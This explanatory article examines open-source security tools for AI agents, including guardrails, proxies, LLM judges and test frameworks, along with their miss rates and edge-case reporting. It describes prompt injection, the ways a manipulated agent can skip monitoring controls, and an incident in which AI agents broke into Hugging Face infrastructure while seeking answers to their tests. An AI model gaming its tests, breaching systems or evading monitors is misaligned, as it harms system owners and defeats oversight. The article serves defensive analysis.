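# Open-sourcing security tools for AI agents: what many deployers add and what attackers learn

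## What are security tools for AI agents, and what does open-sourcing one make public?

Security tools for AI agents are programs that limit, check or test what an agent does. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it call services, run code and send messages as well as answer questions. In 2026, large companies and independent developers released security tools for agents as open source, under licences that let anyone read, run, change and share the code. One reason publishers give is that agents meet more situations than any single team can foresee, so other users will find problems the developers missed. The long-standing objection is that attackers can also read the code and study how to evade the tool.

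### Why an agent is harder to secure than a chatbot

When a chatbot produces bad text, a person usually reads it before anything else happens, but an agent often acts without that check. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* describes enterprise systems that open email, pull customer records, write and run code, and act across dozens of connected services, so a mistake has effects outside the conversation.

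To do this work, the agent needs credentials, the passwords and keys that open a company's other systems. It also reads text that strangers wrote, such as incoming mail, web pages and support tickets. A language model receives its instructions and this material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material an agent reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions. Every mailbox and web page the agent reads therefore adds to its attack surface, the set of points where an outsider can try to influence or enter a system. Prompt injection usually just makes a chatbot without tools give a strange answer, but it can make an agent that holds the company's keys send them to an outsider.

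### One request, from the agent to an outside service

A deployer is an organisation that runs security tools in front of its own AI agents. Suppose one deployer is a manufacturer whose agent pays its suppliers. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it, finds the matching order and prepares a payment request to the bank's web service. Several kinds of security tool can act on that request at different points along its route.

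The test suite is a collection of scenarios, each with an expected outcome, that engineers run against the agent before it goes live and whenever they change it. RAMPART, which Microsoft open-sourced in May 2026, is a framework for writing these tests. An engineer describes a scenario, such as an invoice containing an injected instruction, and a small adapter connects the test to the agent. The framework then runs the exchange, checks which tools the agent called and what side effects followed, and reports a pass or a fail, as with any other software test.

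Because a language model can behave differently on two identical runs, RAMPART can repeat a test and require a minimum pass rate. Microsoft gives the example of an action that must be safe in at least 80% of runs. Passing is stronger evidence when the test has more runs. An agent that is safe only 70% of the time would pass a 20-run version of that test about 24% of the time, and a 100-run version about 2% of the time. The deployer has to choose the threshold, and 80% would be an odd choice for a payments agent because it allows one bad payment in five.

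Once the agent is running, a sandbox limits which files, networks and programs it can reach. The operating system enforces these limits. The payments agent might have access only to the invoice folder, the order database and the bank's address. A sandbox doesn't evaluate whether a payment is honest, so it allows a fraudulent one if it goes to a permitted address.

A guardrail is software that checks what an agent reads or does and allows it, blocks it or escalates it, usually to a person. Many guardrails apply static rules, which are fixed patterns that produce the same result every time they match. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April 2026, puts such a check inside the agent's software. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit's policy engine intercepts each action before execution and adds less than a tenth of a millisecond in 99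 cases out of 100. The manufacturer might write a rule that no payment above 5,000 euros goes out without approval. That rule is part of its policy, the deployer's statement of what its agent may do, which is separate from the code that enforces it.

The request then leaves the agent's software and reaches a proxy, a program that the agent's network traffic must pass through. Pipelock, developed by Joshua Waldrep, is a proxy with static rules. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* describes its basic idea as a separation of powers, in which the agent holds the secrets but has no direct network access, and the proxy has network access but holds no secrets. Pipelock scans each request in 11 layers, which include comparing the destination with a blocklist, searching the contents for 48 patterns of credentials and account numbers, and capping how much data may go to any one domain. When the bank's response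 comes back, Pipelock uses 25 more patterns to search it for injected instructions. If a check times out or cannot parse its input, Pipelock blocks the traffic.

Waldrep defends this placement over that of most rival tools, which are add-ons that the agent's software has to call. He told Help Net Security that a manipulated agent can skip the controls meant to monitor it. His objection applies at least partly to Microsoft's toolkit, which attaches to agent frameworks at their own extension points, although Microsoft says it built the check into the execution path because optional security tends to go unused. Pipelock relies on the deployer to configure the network so that no route bypasses the proxy. The proxy also has less information, because it has to work from the traffic, while a rule inside the agent's software can refer to an action by name, with its amount and its approver.

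Pattern matching cannot settle some requests. For example, whether a payment complies with "pay only for goods we ordered" depends on what the invoice says. An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether a request complies with a written policy. CrabTrap, an open-source proxy, uses one on outgoing requests. A trained classifier is a narrower tool that has learned from labelled examples to score text for one property, such as the presence of an injected instruction. Meta's LlamaFirewall includes one. Judges and classifiers can catch wording that rule writers did not anticipate, but they run more slowly than a pattern match and their verdicts are harder to predict.

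All these tools make two kinds of errors. A false block stops a legitimate action, and a miss lets a harmful one through. Tightening a rule usually reduces misses but increases false blocks, so tool authors look for ways to lessen this tradeoff. For example, any string of sixteen digits might be a payment card number, so Pipelock adds the Luhn check, an arithmetic test that real card numbers pass and that rules out about nine in ten random strings of digits.

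Suppose one supplier uses sixteen-digit order numbers and computes the last digit by the same formula. All its order numbers pass the Luhn check, and the proxy may stop every payment that quotes one. This is an edge case, a situation that the tool's developers did not foresee and in which the tool fails or gives the wrong verdict. Waldrep could hardly have known about that supplier, but the manufacturer would discover the problem within a week.

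### What a release contains

The words "open source" on such a tool promise the code. The verdict on a given request depends on a good deal more, and a release can contain any of these parts:

- **Code.** The program that intercepts, checks and blocks. Microsoft's toolkit carries the MIT licence and Pipelock the Apache 2.0 licence, and both permit commercial reuse.
- **Default rules.** The patterns that apply before a deployer has written anything, such as Pipelock's credential patterns.
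- **Model weights.** The numbers, fixed by training, with which a classifier or an LLM judge computes its verdict.
- **Prompts and configurations.** The written instructions that steer a judge or an agent. GitLab, a platform for software development, publishes the configurations of agent workflows for code review and security review, as it explains in *Building AI security in the open* (2026).
- **Test cases.** Scenarios with expected outcomes, including attacks.
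- **Deployers' policies.** The manufacturer's payment limits and its list of approved suppliers.
- **Logs.** Records of what the agent read and did, and of each verdict.

Policies and logs belong to the deployers, and neither the MIT nor the Apache licence requires anyone to share them. These records also reveal edge cases. The troublesome order number is in the manufacturer's log, but the public version of the tool stays the same until someone at the manufacturer reports the problem and the maintainer accepts a change. The maintainer is the person or company that decides what goes into the shared version. Waldrep maintains Pipelock, and Microsoft maintains the toolkit.

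Test cases may or may not become public. Microsoft complains that lessons from red teaming, in which specialists attack a system on its owner's behalf, tend to stay in individual reports, even though an attack on one agent often works on another with small changes. With RAMPART, a team can turn such a lesson into a test that runs again after every change. The framework supplies attack strategies and the logic for evaluating results, and each team writes the tests for its own agent. Those tests stay in the team's own repository unless the team publishes them, so an open framework makes sharing easier but doesn't ensure it.

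Open weights are different from open source code, and a company can release one without the other. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, defines open-weight models in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) as models that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, SpaceXAI had published the code of its coding agent Grok Build but was still only planning to release the weights of its Grok models. An engineer also learns less from inspecting weights than from inspecting code. The engineer can predict a static rule's verdict by reading it, but weights are billions of numbers, so the engineer has to run the model to see what it outputs.

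Someone with white-box access to a defence can inspect its code or weights, while someone with black-box access can only send it inputs and see its verdicts. Publishing any part of a tool gives everyone white-box access to that part, including adaptive attackers, who study a particular defence and tailor their attacks to it. Well-meaning researchers get the same access. When they find a flaw, the custom in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maintainer privately and publish after a fix or an agreed delay.

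### The Open Secure AI Alliance

When Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, it wrote that it hoped to move the project to a foundation because no single vendor should control the governance of agents. On 27 July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition formed on a similar premise to develop and share open tools for securing software and agents.

NVIDIA's announcement lists what alliance members contribute. NVIDIA released NOOA, a research framework meant to make agent behaviour easier to test and audit. HPE contributes to SPIFFE/SPIRE, a set of standards for verifying the identity of agents and services, and Microsoft has a system of cooperating agents that looks for exploitable bugs. Unlike Pipelock, none of the named contributions checks an agent's outgoing requests. So far the alliance looks more like a collection of its members' own projects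 than the publisher of a common tool.

Counts of the alliance's founding members differ because members added later were also given that label. The Linux Foundation's launch-day post names 37 partners, including itself and NVIDIA, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* reported "nearly 40". By early August, NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* put membership above 120. As of 25 October, NVIDIA's original announcement listed 122 names and called all of them inaugural partners. GitLab was not on that list, although it had announced six days earlier that it was joining.

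The alliance makes two arguments for openness. The first is that defenders need tools they can run on their own machines, because a vendor's service may fail them in an emergency. The second is that many outside readers will find weaknesses that the developers overlooked. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice-president, made the second argument in IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*, saying that independent researchers can review one another's solutions and spot the industry's blind spots. The alliance's main evidence, an intrusion at Hugging Face, is relevant only to the first argument.

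On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. It did not then know which model drove the attack; the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) later traced the intrusion to OpenAI models that were looking for the answers to tests OpenAI staff had set them. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried leading commercial models, which it could use only through their providers' services. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, even though the team was investigating the attack.

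The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware, and says it did in hours what would usually take days. No attacker data or credentials left Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face does not name the commercial models, but the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Fortune observed in *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that the choice of a Chinese model drew even more attention than the attack.

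Some later accounts credit open models with more than Hugging Face's own post does. NVIDIA credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the intrusion, and the Linux Foundation writes that Hugging Face could analyse and remedy the attack only because it had open models. Hugging Face's post credits GLM-5.2 with the forensic analysis. It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident, and adds that this is no argument against safety measures on hosted models. A closed provider could also have removed the false block by granting vetted responders an exception, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the data outside. The model that helped was a general-purpose one with open weights, so the episode offers no evidence on whether publishing a guardrail's source code makes it better or easier to evade. The relationship between NVIDIA and Hugging Face has also changed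 since July, and *Nvidia Hands Over the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation*, in Open Source For You, describes Hugging Face as now part of NVIDIA.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing at the launch, and Infosecurity Magazine could not find out why. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, told the magazine that the major model developers need to take part. They were still absent in October, as was Meta, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). When asked about OpenAI, NVIDIA's Mark Weatherford said hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, but he did not say whether OpenAI was one of them.

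OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped start an earlier security group, the Coalition for Secure AI (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium*, 2024). OpenAI and Google also signed the open letter in support of open models that preceded the alliance. Their absence from the alliance therefore shouldn't be read as a refusal to cooperate on security. It still matters for the problem NVIDIA chose as its example, because if the models that failed Hugging Face were Anthropic's, the company that could change their guardrails is outside the group.

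NVIDIA has reasons beyond security for wanting the alliance. Weatherford told Tech.eu that the company was trying to get ahead of discussions in Washington about new laws on open and closed models, and the launch post includes a request for policymakers to treat open models and tools as defensive assets. Companies that run models on their own infrastructure also need chips, which NVIDIA sells. Concern about NVIDIA's influence presumably contributed to the alliance's move to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, which Virtualization & Cloud Review describes as a change to neutral governance in *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

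It is still unclear how neutral governance would work in practice. The alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, describes the alliance's aims and has a diagram of the layers of an agent system, a membership form and one draft for comment, the SAFE guidelines on sharing findings from AI incidents. The page has no charter that sets out who would maintain a shared tool or how a deployer's edge case would be added to it.

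## Why would such a tool improve as more teams use it?

On 21 April 2026, Brex, a company that sells corporate cards and expense software, published CrabTrap, the proxy with an LLM judge. Brex's co-founder Pedro Franceschi (2026) explained in *CrabTrap* that the company's agents talk to a specific set of services, and that teams with other agents, services and policies will find "edge cases and patterns we can't hit alone".

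This differs from the Open Secure AI Alliance's point about outside reviewers. Reviewers look for flaws in the code, while deployers can run into them during ordinary work without ever reading the code. The benefit Franceschi expects therefore depends on how many organisations run CrabTrap and what they do about its mistakes.

### How CrabTrap reaches a verdict

Brex gives its agents real credentials and runs them on OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into an agent. Franceschi complains that existing guardrails were either so restrictive that an agent couldn't do its job or so specific to one setup that they didn't scale. Brex decided to check network traffic through a proxy instead, because a proxy works the same way whatever framework or programming language the agent uses.

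The deployer changes two settings in the agent's environment so that the agent's web requests go to the CrabTrap proxy first. Most of these requests are encrypted, so CrabTrap presents its own certificate to the agent, which lets it decrypt and read them. If a request passes, CrabTrap opens a second encrypted connection to the real destination. The deployer can also add firewall rules that stop the agent from connecting to anything except the proxy.

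CrabTrap first checks each request against static rules. A rule compares the web address with a pattern and can be limited to certain kinds of request, such as those that read data. A matching rule decides the request in microseconds, and deny rules override allow rules. If no rule matches, the request goes to the LLM judge, along with the deployer's plain-language policy for that agent. The judge returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The log records whether a rule or the judge made each decision, according to Brex's *CrabTrap* product page. For the manufacturer's payments agent, one static rule could allow every read from the order database, and the judge would then decide only on the payments.

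Writing the policy is hard, and Franceschi says Brex knows from expense policies that a reasonable-sounding rule often blocks things it shouldn't. CrabTrap therefore includes an agent that samples the requests the deployer's agent has already made and drafts a policy to fit them. Brex expected rough drafts, but it reports that a few days of traffic produced policies that agreed with human judgement on the "vast majority" of requests set aside for testing, though it gives no percentage. Because the draft is based on what the agent has been doing, it may allow more than the agent should do. Brex's logs showed so many useless requests that its engineers removed some of the agents' tools.

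Before a new policy goes live, CrabTrap can replay thousands of past requests against it in minutes and list the verdicts that would change. The manufacturer could learn, for example, that a stricter payment rule would have stopped 40 legitimate payments last month. But the replay covers only requests that the manufacturer's agent has already made, so it cannot include the supplier who changes its order numbers next month, or anything that another company's agent has encountered. Brex's own replays have the same limit, which is why it wants other companies to deploy the tool.

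Brex says that in one production use, the judge ran on fewer than 3% of requests, because agents settle into routines and engineers turn the most frequent requests into static rules. This is good evidence that the judge adds little delay, which was the first thing everyone asked Brex about. The figure doesn't measure accuracy, and Brex published neither a false-block rate nor a miss rate. At a 3% rate, an agent that makes 100,000 requests a month would send the judge 3,000, and these would be the unfamiliar ones, where edge cases are most likely. A static rule that is too broad can also cause errors, and the judge never sees the requests that the rule lets through.

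Franceschi gives two other reasons for publishing. Brex had found no safe way to deploy agents like OpenClaw and thinks others can use what it built. Brex also wants to develop its planned features in public, such as a way for agents to request extra permissions. The post ends with a link to job openings, so recruitment may have been another benefit. Only the argument about edge cases is a reason to expect the tool to become more accurate. Franceschi could offer no evidence for it on the day of release, and he calls CrabTrap experimental.

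### What has to be true

The prediction rests on five premises:

1. Deployers differ, so each one meets situations that the others haven't met.
2. When the tool fails, somebody notices.
3. The person who notices reports it to the maintainer.
4. A fix for one deployer helps others.
5. The others install the fix.

The sixteen-digit order numbers from the manufacturer's supplier would pass the first test easily. Few other companies buy from that supplier, and Brex probably doesn't.

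Some experimental evidence also suggests that deployers differ in ways that matter to a guardrail. *AgentDojo* is a public set of agent tasks with planted injections, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) used it to test five language models as judges in office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. The score was the probability that a judge rates a random violation as more suspicious than a random harmless case, so 0.5 is chance. The smallest judge scored 0.84 on office work and 0.44 on Slack. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did worst in banking, at 0.55, while the largest judge, a Qwen model, did best there, at 0.88. Each setting had only 5 to 14 injections, so the individual scores are rough.

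The same paper found a larger gap with Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content. It caught 85% of the violations in a curated set but only 54% of the AgentDojo injections, with about the same rate of false blocks. A team that had tested it only on the curated set would have greatly overestimated how many injections it would catch.

### A false block interrupts work, but a miss may leave no trace

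CrabTrap's wrong denials are usually easier to notice than its wrong approvals. If it blocks a legitimate payment, the supplier soon asks for its money, and an engineer finds the denial in the log. But if it lets an agent send a customer list to an outsider, the agent finishes its task and nobody has a reason to open the log. Some wrong approvals are obvious, such as one that lets an agent delete a production database, but leaks and small frauds are much easier to overlook.

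Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, illustrate how much harder it is to study missed dangerous actions than false blocks. In the agent's auto mode, a language model judges the agent's actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by employees. The test for misses used only 52 real dangerous actions, and the judge let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

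The sample was small because an agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone had to catch it. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that everyone overlooked, and the judge's miss rate on those is unknown.

People are also bad at noticing dangerous commands. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and approve or refuse the agent's commands. In each session, the vendor swapped one command for a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

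Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of those, about one in twenty. If that is typical, a person watching the agent would notice very few of the guardrail's misses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people who were. But they saw each command before it ran, whereas a deployer usually learns of a miss only from its consequences.

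False blocks can go unnoticed too. When auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task or asks the user for permission. If the agent finds another way by itself, a false block is less annoying but easier to miss. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. The payroll company Gusto found at least one denial in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic takes as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. That figure isn't enough evidence by itself, because most of the denials could have been mistakes. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, about one in ten sessions of 26 tool calls would contain a false block.

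Misses may also be harder to fix once someone has found them. *StepGuard* (2026) classifies by cause all 575 errors made by its model, which checks an agent's actions before they run. Two causes explained 69% of the false blocks: harmless uses of sensitive tools, and suspicious material that the agent had handled safely. The two largest causes of misses explained only 37%. A maintainer can therefore expect a bigger improvement from correcting one cause of false blocks than from correcting one cause of misses, although these shares depend on how the paper defines its categories.

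Deliberate testing does find misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode with synthetic cases and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that had worked. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, and the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Years of ordinary use might not have produced this improvement, which came from a team paid to look for misses.

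*Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a similar improvement for a guardrail in commercial use. Its test set had 2,000 conversation turns, 996 of which the guardrail should have blocked. The basic version missed 249 of these. Adding an allowlist, a list of what the guardrail should let through, reduced the misses to 99, and revising the list reduced them to 47. False blocks stayed at 36 or 37 throughout. Every miss was visible because the turns had already been labelled with the right answer, unlike those in a deployer's log.

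If users report mostly false blocks, their reports could make the tool less safe. The easiest way to fix a false block is often to loosen a rule, which causes more misses. Auto mode has a quick first check that blocks anything doubtful, followed by a slower check of whatever the first one flagged. The second check reduced false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but misses on the 52 real cases rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic measured both rates and accepted the increase in misses. A maintainer who hears only from users with blocked requests would see the drop in false blocks but not the rise in misses.

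### From a noticed failure to an installed fix

Suppose the manufacturer's engineer has found out why the proxy stops payments to the supplier. She can add an exception to the manufacturer's own configuration and have the payments running again within minutes. Reporting the problem would take longer, because she would have to write an example without the supplier's details and perhaps ask a lawyer whether she may send it, and by then her own problem would already be solved. Because CrabTrap's rules are easy to change, each deployer can fix its own problems quickly but has much less reason to report them.

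A company that hosts its tool can find some failures without waiting for reports. For its August figures, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. CrabTrap stores its log in a database on the deployer's side, so Brex presumably hears of a failure only if the deployer reports it. More users should improve a closed service too, and the company running it may well learn faster from each of them.

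A fix helps other teams only if it changes a part of the tool they share. In auto mode, Anthropic ships a fixed set of instructions that tells the judge how to work out what an action does and whether the user authorised it. A better instruction for reading a chain of commands therefore helps every deployer. Each deployer can also fill in three slots within these instructions, for what it trusts, what to block and what to exempt. These entries are specific to the deployer, so adding a server to one company's trusted list helps only that company.

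According to the software vendor Hyrax, the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode to block actions that contact other people, such as sending Slack messages. That rule would be useless to a company whose agent answers customers on Slack, so it belongs in Garner's own policy, and a maintainer would be right to keep it out of the shared version.

CrabTrap has the same division, and its most impressive result is on the local side. The policies that matched human judgement came from Brex's traffic and suit Brex's agents. Other deployers wouldn't benefit much from those policies, but they can run the policy builder on their own traffic and would benefit from improvements to it. The first and fourth premises are therefore in tension. A deployer that is very different from the rest will find more new edge cases, but fewer of its fixes will be useful to anyone else. The most valuable reports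 come from unusual deployers who run into faults in the shared code.

Publishers may also hold back part of a fix. *Persona Guardrail* released its test examples but not its production prompt, citing security risks and proprietary details. Other deployers can use the examples to check whether their own guardrails make the same errors, but they can't copy the prompt.

Finally, deployers have to install the fix. The operator of a hosted service can update it for every customer at once, but each CrabTrap deployer has to fetch the new version and check that it still works with any local changes. A new prompt for the judge might correct one verdict and alter others, so a careful deployer will test it first. Replay should make this easier, although Franceschi describes it as a way of testing policies, not new versions of the software. Delay matters more when the fix is for a miss, because attackers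 can also learn from the published change what the old version let through.

### How many deployers would it take?

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the number of deployers and their willingness to report affect the result. It is not an estimate for CrabTrap.

Suppose a tool has many edge cases, and each month a deployer has a chance *p* of meeting any particular one. When it does, there is a chance *r* that the maintainer receives a usable report. The chance that one deployer reveals the case in one month is then *p* × *r*, and the chance that it doesn't is 1 − *pr*. With *n* deployers over *t* months, the case stays hidden only if this happens *n* × *t* times in a row. When *pr* is small, the probability of that is very close to e^(−*ntpr*), so:

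share of edge cases found = 1 − e^(−*n*·*t*·*p*·*r*)

After one year (*t* = 12), the model gives these results:

| Deployers | Monthly chance of meeting a given case | Cases reported when met | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | all | 11% |
| 50 | 1% | all | 99.8% |
| 50 | 1% | one in twenty | 26% |
| 50 | 0.01% | all | 6% |

The first two rows show Franceschi's argument at its strongest. One company working alone finds about a ninth of the cases, and fifty companies find nearly all of them. In the third row, the same fifty companies rarely report anything, and most of the benefit disappears. In this model, fifty companies that report one case in twenty contribute no more than two and a half that report everything. A maintainer could gain as much by making reporting easier as by finding many more users.

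Someone has to notice a failure and then report it, so *r* combines two of the premises. Suppose the fifty deployers report half of the failures they notice, and that they notice every false block but only one miss in twenty, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught what auto mode had missed. With *p* at 1%, they find 95% of the false blocks in a year and 14% of the misses.

The model also assumes that deployers meet edge cases independently, which is unrealistic if they resemble one another. The fifty deployers might instead form five groups of ten, with each group's members running the same agents on the same services and meeting the same cases in the same month. If they reported every case they met, they would find only 45% of the cases in a year, compared with 99.8% for fifty independent deployers. Similarity matters less when reports are rare, because all ten members of a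 group have a chance to report each case. If deployers reported one case in twenty, the groups would find 21%, compared with 26% for independent deployers. These percentages exclude cases that none of the fifty could ever meet. Fifty software companies, for example, would never find the edge cases that occur only in a hospital, however long they ran the tool.

Real edge cases also vary in how often they occur, usually with a few common ones and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose a tool has 400 edge cases in four groups of 100, and each deployer's monthly chance of hitting a given case is 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%, depending on the group. If deployers report every case they hit, 5 deployers find about 52 cases in a year, 50 find about 151, 500 find about 251, and 5,000 find about 345. Each tenfold increase in deployers adds roughly 100 cases, so each additional case takes more deployers to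 find than the one before.

Software testers have measured this pattern in fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it fail. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed tests of almost 300 open-source programs and found that doubling the number of machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but that finding new bugs at a steady rate takes exponentially more machines. They calculated the effect of extra machines by speeding up the recorded runs and assumed perfect coordination between machines, so testers would need more machines in practice.

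Extra machines all run the same fuzzer, but a new deployer may bring a kind of agent that nobody has tried with the tool. Cases that were impossible before can then turn up in the first week. A new deployer is therefore most valuable when it differs from the existing ones.

A maintainer can estimate whether more use would still reveal many new failures. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares software testing with a survey of species in a rainforest, where most species are rare and any sample misses some. Ecologists use the number of species they have seen only once to estimate how much they have missed. In the simplest version, if a maintainer has received 200 reports and 40 of them describe a case reported only once, the chance that the next report describes a new case is about 20%. This works only for failures that people notice and report, so a run of familiar reports could mean that the maintainer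 has heard about nearly all the false blocks while most of the missed attacks remain unknown.

If failures are accidental, the rare cases that remain unfound are less worrying than their number suggests. With the 400 edge cases above, a deployer would encounter about 1.1 a month at first. After fifty deployers have reported everything for a year, and everyone has installed fixes that work, it would encounter about 0.07 a month, or fewer than one a year. Fixing 38% of the cases would remove 94% of the encounters, because the most common cases tend to be found and fixed first. This reasoning fails when someone is trying to cause the failure, because an attacker who finds a case that an ordinary deployer would encounter once in a thousand years may be able to trigger it every day.

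## Do edge cases found by deployers reach the shared tool?

Deployers have publicly reported few failures that they found while using agent security tools in ordinary work. These tools are only months old, so older projects that share detection rules are a better guide. Users of those projects send useful reports, but many reports arrive late or describe something that isn't a fault, and someone has to sort them.

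### From a log entry to a release

The manufacturer's engineer knows that her proxy mistakes a supplier's order numbers for card numbers. Before other companies can benefit from that knowledge, she has to write an example that the maintainer can run, send it to the right place and show that the fault lies in the shared rules. Then the maintainer has to fix the rules and publish a release.

The engineer probably can't send the log entry itself. CrabTrap, for instance, logs every request without redacting sensitive data such as the headers that carry credentials, according to the repository tracker SourcePulse. She therefore needs to replace the secrets and the supplier's details. But if she swaps the order number for sixteen random digits, about nine times in ten the new number will fail the Luhn check, the proxy will let it through, and the maintainer will conclude that nothing is wrong.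 She has to understand the failure before she can write a useful example.

Tool authors can make logs safer to share. Microsoft's *Changelog* (2026) for the Agent Governance Toolkit lists a change that limits exported audit records to an approved set of fields. Deployers are then less likely to leak a secret by accident, but the export may omit the field that explains the verdict.

An LLM judge's mistakes are harder to reproduce. Its verdict depends on the request, the deployer's written policy and the model, so the maintainer needs all three, and the policy may be confidential. The judge may also give a different verdict when given the same inputs again. A careful engineer could report that it denied a payment in 7 of 20 runs, but few will do this for a problem they have already worked around.

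Where to send a report depends on the error. A false block can usually go into a public issue, an entry in the project's list of reported problems. A miss calls for coordinated disclosure, because attackers could learn from a public report what the tool lets through. In its *Security Policy* for CrabTrap, Brex asks for an email with eight items, including steps to reproduce the problem, a demonstration of its impact and advice on how to fix it. Brex gives low priority to reports that lack any of those three, citing the volume of AI-generated scanner findings.

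The policy covers the proxy, the administration pages, certificates, audit logging and access control, but doesn't mention the judge's verdicts. If the judge approves a request that leaks a customer list, the deployer might reasonably wonder whether this is a vulnerability in CrabTrap, a badly written policy or the kind of mistake any LLM judge sometimes makes. Brex pays no bounties and says the best way to help is to send a pull request (a proposed change to the code). This probably discourages deployers who have found a problem but don't know how to fix it.

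Many reports that reach the maintainer should not change the shared tool, because the problem is in one deployer's policy. But what counts as policy rather than shared code can change. In March 2026, Microsoft moved hard-coded security rules from seven modules of its toolkit into configuration files, with ten sample policies as starting points. Deployers can now change a rule without touching the code. This is sensible, but it also makes a bad default look like the deployer's own setting, and an engineer who corrects it locally has little reason to tell Microsoft.

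These losses multiply. If half of the remaining cases were lost at each of four steps (diagnosing the failure, writing a safe example, sending it and getting a maintainer's attention), one in sixteen noticed failures would lead to a fix. The one-half rate is invented, but the result is close to the one-in-twenty reporting rate at which, in the earlier model, most of the benefit of having fifty deployers disappeared.

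### What the repositories of agent tools show

About a month after its release, CrabTrap had 634 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. A star is a bookmark that takes one click. Downloads are slightly better evidence of use, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, and one person may try a tool for only an afternoon. Neither stars nor downloads measure how many organisations run CrabTrap in front of working agents, let alone how many have reported a wrong verdict.

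Brex's earlier open-source work suggests that outside reports may be scarce. A July 2024 copy of Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / brexhq issue stats* covers 21 issues and 106 pull requests, and 20 of the issues concern Substation, a Brex tool for processing security data. People with no previous tie to the repositories opened four of the issues and three of the pull requests. The rest came from people who had already contributed code or been given access, but some of them may have worked outside Brex, so the count of outsiders could be too low. On average, issues took about a month to close and pull requests took five days. Deployers can apparently get a quicker result by sending a finished fix than by describing the problem, although maintainers' own pull requests probably account for much of the difference.

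The first public criticism of CrabTrap appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, when Brex published the tool. Several commenters objected to any security control that works by probability. One called 99% security a failing grade, and another replied that 99% is usually the best anyone can do, which is why defenders use several layers. Some critics seemed to think CrabTrap relied on the judge alone, and other commenters pointed out that it also uses static rules.

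One commenter asked whether the judge and the agent use models from the same family, since an injection that fools one may fool the other. The same commenter noted that the judge receives only the outgoing request, which may not contain enough information to identify it as harmful. Another thought a proxy was better suited to recording what an agent tried to send than to blocking it. A deployer can respond by using a different model for the judge or adding a sandbox.

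The comment thread was a useful design review, but no commenter describes running CrabTrap or gives an example of a request it misjudged, so it isn't evidence from deployment. Several commenters were building competing or related products, and some comments were accused of being advertisements written by AI. Most readers had presumably known about the tool for only a few hours, so the lack of reported edge cases isn't evidence that CrabTrap has few.

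A post on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, claims 72 hours of using CrabTrap in production. It describes CrabTrap as a Rust program that judges the responses an agent receives, but Brex's CrabTrap is written mostly in Go and judges the requests an agent sends. The author may have been using a different tool, so the post shouldn't count as a deployment report.

Microsoft's toolkit has a longer public record. When the project moved from personal repositories to Microsoft's in March 2026, its team notified 89 people who had starred the old ones. Rubin Lake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an undated review written after several further releases, counts roughly 6,180 stars and 1,105 forks (copies people make to change or keep the code). It reports that one maintainer does most of the work and found no cited production deployments. The tracking page *microsoft/agent-governance-toolkit*,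 from beam, lists 155 contributors. One maintainer could still do most of the work, because someone who corrects one line of documentation counts as a contributor.

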